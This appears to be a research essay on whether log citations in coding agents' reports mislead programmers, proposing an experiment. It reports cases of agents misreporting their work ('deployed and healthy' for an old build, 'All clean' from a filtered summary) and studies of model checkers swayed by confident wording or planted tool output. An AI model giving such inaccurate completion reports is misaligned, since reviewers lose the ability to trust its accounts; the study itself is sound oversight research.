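If all four are true, an agent that attaches an irrelevant line of output to a false "All tests pass" will mislead more readers. How many more depends on the size of each effect, and the effects measured for web links are small. In the data from Ding and colleagues, random links raised trust by perhaps 0.2 points out of 10, and each extra point of trust went with 0.058 fewer checks per answer. Together, these imply about 0.012 fewer checks per answer, or one fewer check for every 86 answers. This estimate assumes that trust causes the drop in checking, which nobody has shown. If log citations worked exactly as those links did, the trust they added would hardly reduce checking.

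The argument therefore holds only if log citations affect readers more strongly than web links do, or discourage checking in some way other than by raising trust. Both are possible. Law and colleagues showed people recorded steps, which raised ratings of correct data claims far more than links raised trust in either web experiment, although the panel with the steps was already open.

### Invalid citations and trust

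Both experiments with invalid web links found estimated effects slightly above zero, with margins of error that include zero. Kim and colleagues' participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with links. That is a bigger problem for the argument, because a programmer who merges code is accepting a claim, not rating it.

One reply is that the pages in that study often contradicted the answer, while a line of output that reads "28 passed" doesn't contradict "All tests pass", so a programmer who opens it may find nothing wrong. This is true of citations of partial or outdated test runs, but not of a cited line that shows a failure. It also doesn't explain why Kim and colleagues' participants did slightly better even with links they never opened.

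### Whether readers treat a log citation like a web link

A web citation links to something a third party wrote, while a log citation links to a record of the agent's own work. Several differences suggest that people will be harder to fool with a log citation. The reader is often a programmer who can understand test output, can open the log in one click, and will probably have to fix the code if it breaks. The software around the agent also records the output, so the model can't normally invent a log line the way it can invent a web address.

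Expertise and a stake in the result don't make the review easy, though. For *Atlas* (2026), researchers interviewed 12 scientists and research engineers who use agents in fields such as AI and neuroscience. They described difficulty working out how the agents' outputs advanced their research goals.

Logs are also long. In the benchmark from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), real coding sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a short book. A reader can open a cited line in a second, but may need many minutes to find out whether the agent changed the code later in the log. Zhang and colleagues point out that most log displays are meant for developers debugging an agent, and that the detail can overwhelm ordinary users.

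A participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained that citations from browser agents keep users on the agent's own path: "We can only validate by the path they go through". Readers can look for another source on the web, but a log is the only account of what the agent did. A programmer can still rerun the tests, which is a better check than a second website.

#### Genuine output beside a false claim

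Readers may also trust terminal output more than a link. Many users know that language models make things up, but a line like "340 passed" comes from a test program, and a hurried reader could easily take it as proof of the claim beside it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes several real cases of this kind from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The output did contain a healthy result, but it was for an older version of the code, which was still running. The new build hadn't started.

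In another session, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks and formats code, and filtered the output down to a summary, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." Yang and colleagues argue that displaying the summary next to the claim would have revealed that the claim was unsupported, because the summary shows only that the check ran. But a reader would need to know that Biome can print this summary alongside errors, as it did when someone ran it again later. To anyone else, "No fixes applied" may well sound like confirmation.

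Nobody seems to have measured whether people find terminal output more convincing than a web link, so the claim that they do is conjecture. The effect probably depends a lot on the reader.

### Whether trust reduces checking of the log

Programmers may check an agent's report out of routine, whether or not they trust it. Many teams run tests automatically before anyone can merge a change, so a citation that makes "All tests pass" more believable does no damage there. But there is no automatic check for an agent's claim that it read all 221 modules of a service, or for its explanation of why a bug occurred.

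For web answers, the link between trust and checking is only a weak correlation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons and colleagues' experiment on checking tables against articles, reports a stronger correlation, but between trust and acceptance rather than checking. People who trusted the AI more accepted more of its entries (r = 0.57), so differences in trust account for about a third of the variation in acceptance. Part of this correlation comes from the group that saw the AI's explanations, which both trusted the AI more and accepted more entries. People who happened to notice few errors would also tend to accept more entries and to trust the AI more.

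The argument could hold without this premise. A citation marker after "All tests pass" might lead a programmer to skip the log without changing how credible they rate the report. They might skip it because the evidence seems to be available if anyone needs it, or because a colleague can check it later. Knor and colleagues' finding that respected sources made people less likely to verify an answer would fit this explanation as well as one based on trust.

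### Whether less checking lets more false claims through

People often discover a false claim without reading the log. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to repair a database and reported that its change "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Restarting was quicker and more reliable than looking for the fault in the log or the code, where the user would have had to notice that a new routine threw away every database instruction because each one began with a comment.

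This objection is reasonable, but the cases behind it are a biased sample. Yang and colleagues found them by looking for sessions in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, which excludes false claims that nobody noticed. In their separate random sample of 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. The sample doesn't show how many of these claims the users caught. Late discovery also creates extra work, since the cases that users did challenge took 4.3 further user turns on average to sort out, and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

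The harm a log citation can do depends on which checks it leads people to skip. In the user study for *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who judged an agent's work mainly by its final output often checked that the expected files existed, but not that their contents were right. With an interface that laid out the agent's workflow, people who combined checks of the output, the workflow and other evidence reached the right verdict in 11 of 13 sessions. They chose their own methods, so they may have been more careful people to begin with. Still, a log citation that leads a programmer to skip rerunning the tests could let through many more false claims than one that only saves a glance at one line.

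### Letting a model check the log

This may not matter, because a language model can read the whole log and compare it with the report. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes the report and the log of the work that preceded it, picks out the claims it can check, and compares each one with the log. It then returns a verdict with evidence and an explanation.

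In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model, given the same material and asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. These rates imply that about 484 of the claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the plain request missed about 195 and raised 78.

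A checker this good would limit the harm more than removing the citations would. Suppose, with invented acceptance rates, that readers accept 60% of false claims without log citations and 75% with invalid ones. Without a checker, they would accept 290 of 484 false claims when there are no citations and 363 when there are invalid ones. If readers reject everything FaithDetector flags, those numbers fall to 38 and 47. This assumes that readers don't trust the unflagged claims more because of the checker. That assumption may not hold, since people using Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned interface were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted when they had its green ticks.

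Older models did much worse. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether customer service agents had completed their tasks. At best, a judge had a 65% chance of rating a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would give 50%. The judges were apparently swayed by confident endings. They scored sessions 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used phrases such as "successfully", regardless of the outcome. Yang and colleagues used a far stronger model but also tested it on a different kind of work, so the model may not account for all of the improvement.

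#### Finding the evidence in a long log

Sun and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, tests a harder task. The model has to find a consequential choice that an agent made without asking the user, such as deleting saved data while cleaning up a session, rather than check claims the agent has made. One part of the benchmark uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to such a choice. The model receives each session up to the objection and has to name the choice and cite one or two pieces of the log as evidence.

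With the raw log, the eight models cited at least one of the reference pieces in 34 to 55% of sessions. Sorting the log by task, so that each request appeared next to the agent's actions and replies, raised every model's score, to between 37 and 61%. For three of the models, the average score with the raw log fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest.

These figures probably understate what current models can do. The researchers ran all eight models with reasoning switched off or set to low. A model also got no credit for citing a different part of the log that showed the same thing. But the test was easier than real monitoring in one way, because the researchers told the models that every session contained a choice worth reporting.

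Models, like people, can skip evidence. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which agents often answered questions without reading the passages they had retrieved, and rarely requested the rest of a tool output that was too long to display.

In one of Sun and colleagues' demonstrations, an agent's tests of a connection to an outside service passed only because they reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. A citation to those tests would have been real and relevant, but misleading. The coding agent Codex didn't mention the saved response when working alone. With the researchers' review tools, it found the response in the records and told the user that it hadn't confirmed the live connection.

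#### Whether models defer to tool output

A model that checks logs might give too much weight to text that looks like a record. Bronder (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5 in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* Each conversation asked for the colour code of a made-up item, and Claude could answer with one of three codes or abstain. Bronder planted a wrong code in different parts of the conversation and counted how often Claude gave it as the answer.

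| Where the wrong code appeared | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | – | – |
| An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | – |
| A tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| A tool result labelled "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | – | – |
| Plain text that the user had announced | – | – | 60 of 60 |

Claude may have been following instructions in all three studies. In the first two, it seemed to believe tool results and ignore bare assertions, but the user had told it to retrieve a particular record, and the tool result was that record. In the third, Bronder told Claude to inspect both a tool result and a plain text record, then put them in the same message, and Claude followed the plain text every time. This undermines the interpretation that Claude believes tool results and ignores bare assertions, a tendency that would be worrying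 in a model that reads logs.

Across all 36 trials in each group, Claude gave the planted code 25 times without the "unchecked" label and 18 times with it. The label may have made Claude somewhat more cautious, or the difference may be chance. The label looks useless in the table, which leaves out the 12 trials per group where the planted code happened to be correct. I included those trials because Claude couldn't see the correct code, so it couldn't tell them from the others.

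In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude a tool that reliably looked up the right code. Claude used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code. Bronder tested only one model on one artificial task, with different instructions from the other studies, so the run can't show how often Claude would check in ordinary work.

Earlier research on models that grade answers had mixed results. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that fake quotations and book references strongly influenced most of the models it tested. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), adding genuine references to answers didn't raise the scores from GPT-4o mini, which often called the references unnecessary.

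None of these results can replace an experiment on people. People may not open the log at all, whereas Bronder put the record directly in front of Claude. Claude always used the lookup tool, but checking takes a model little effort, so that isn't evidence that a tired programmer would check. People also bring habits from academic papers and search engines, while a model's treatment of tool output depends on its training. The results on models would be the relevant ones if a company let a model approve agents' work with no human reader.

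### The missing experiment

Yang and colleagues recommend that agents' reports name the record behind each claim, and they note that the effect on readers' decisions is untested. An experiment could test it with the payment module. Working programmers would each read one report ending in "All tests pass" and decide whether to merge the change. They would earn a bonus for merging working code or rejecting broken code.

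The experimenter would prepare two versions of the agent's work. In the true version, the agent makes its last edit, runs the refund tests ("28 passed") and then runs all the tests ("340 passed"). In the false version, the agent runs all the tests first, makes a last edit that breaks two tests in another file, and then runs only the refund tests.

| | No log citation | Valid log citation | Invalid log citation |
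|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim true** | No marker | Marker points to "340 passed" | Marker points to "28 passed" |
| **Claim false** | No marker | Not possible with an accurate log | Marker points to "28 passed" |

An accurate log can't fully support a false claim about the tests, which rules out one of the six groups. The experimenter could include that group by having a faulty test program print "340 passed" when two tests had failed. But its participants would read a different log from the other participants shown false claims, so it would need its own comparison group with the same faulty log and no citation. With only the other five groups, the experiment can measure the presence effect for both true and false claims, but the validity effect only for true ones.

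Every participant should have the same button for opening the full log, so that citations don't give some people access to evidence that others lack. Even with the button, a citation marker both signals that evidence exists and takes the reader directly to one line of it. To separate these effects, an additional group could see a marker that opens the log at the top, as the button does.

The main outcome is whether participants accept the report. The experimenter would also record whether they open the log by any route, whether they rerun the tests, and how long they take.

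#### How many people it would need

The most important comparison is between false claims with no citation and false claims with an invalid one. If p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates in these two groups and p̄ is their average, the number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Suppose invalid citations raise acceptance from 60% to 75%. The average is 67.5%, so n = (1.298 + 0.549)² / 0.0225, or about 152 people per group. That is 304 people for the main comparison and 760 for all five groups.

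A starting rate of 60% is plausible, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed 43 of 71 silent defects. A rise of 15 points may be optimistic, since links in Kim and colleagues' experiment lowered the acceptance of wrong answers, and by only 10 points. Detecting a rise of 10 points would take about 356 people per group, and detecting a rise of 5 points would take about 1,471.

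Asking each person for several judgements would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than it might seem. If each participant judged four false claims and the correlation between each person's judgements were 0.2, the experiment would need 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many judgements as with one judgement per person, or about 244 per group from 61 people. People who come across one false report may also become suspicious of the rest, so the first judgement is the most realistic.

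Measuring whether programmers open the log would require slightly larger groups. If half of them open it when there is no citation, detecting a drop to 35% when there is one would take about 170 people per group.

#### What different results would mean

If invalid citations led people to accept more false claims and open the log less often, that would support the four-premise argument. If people accepted more false claims but opened the log just as often, the citations would be making the claims more convincing without reducing checking, perhaps because readers who open the log take "28 passed" as support. If people opened the log more often and accepted fewer false claims, log citations would be helping even when they were invalid.

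The groups with true claims would show whether log citations help readers tell true reports from false ones or just make readers more willing to accept any report.

The experimenter could test whether less checking causes people to accept more false claims by requiring a random half of each group to read the log before deciding. If the citations raised acceptance of false claims only among people who were free to skip the log, reduced checking would be the likely cause.
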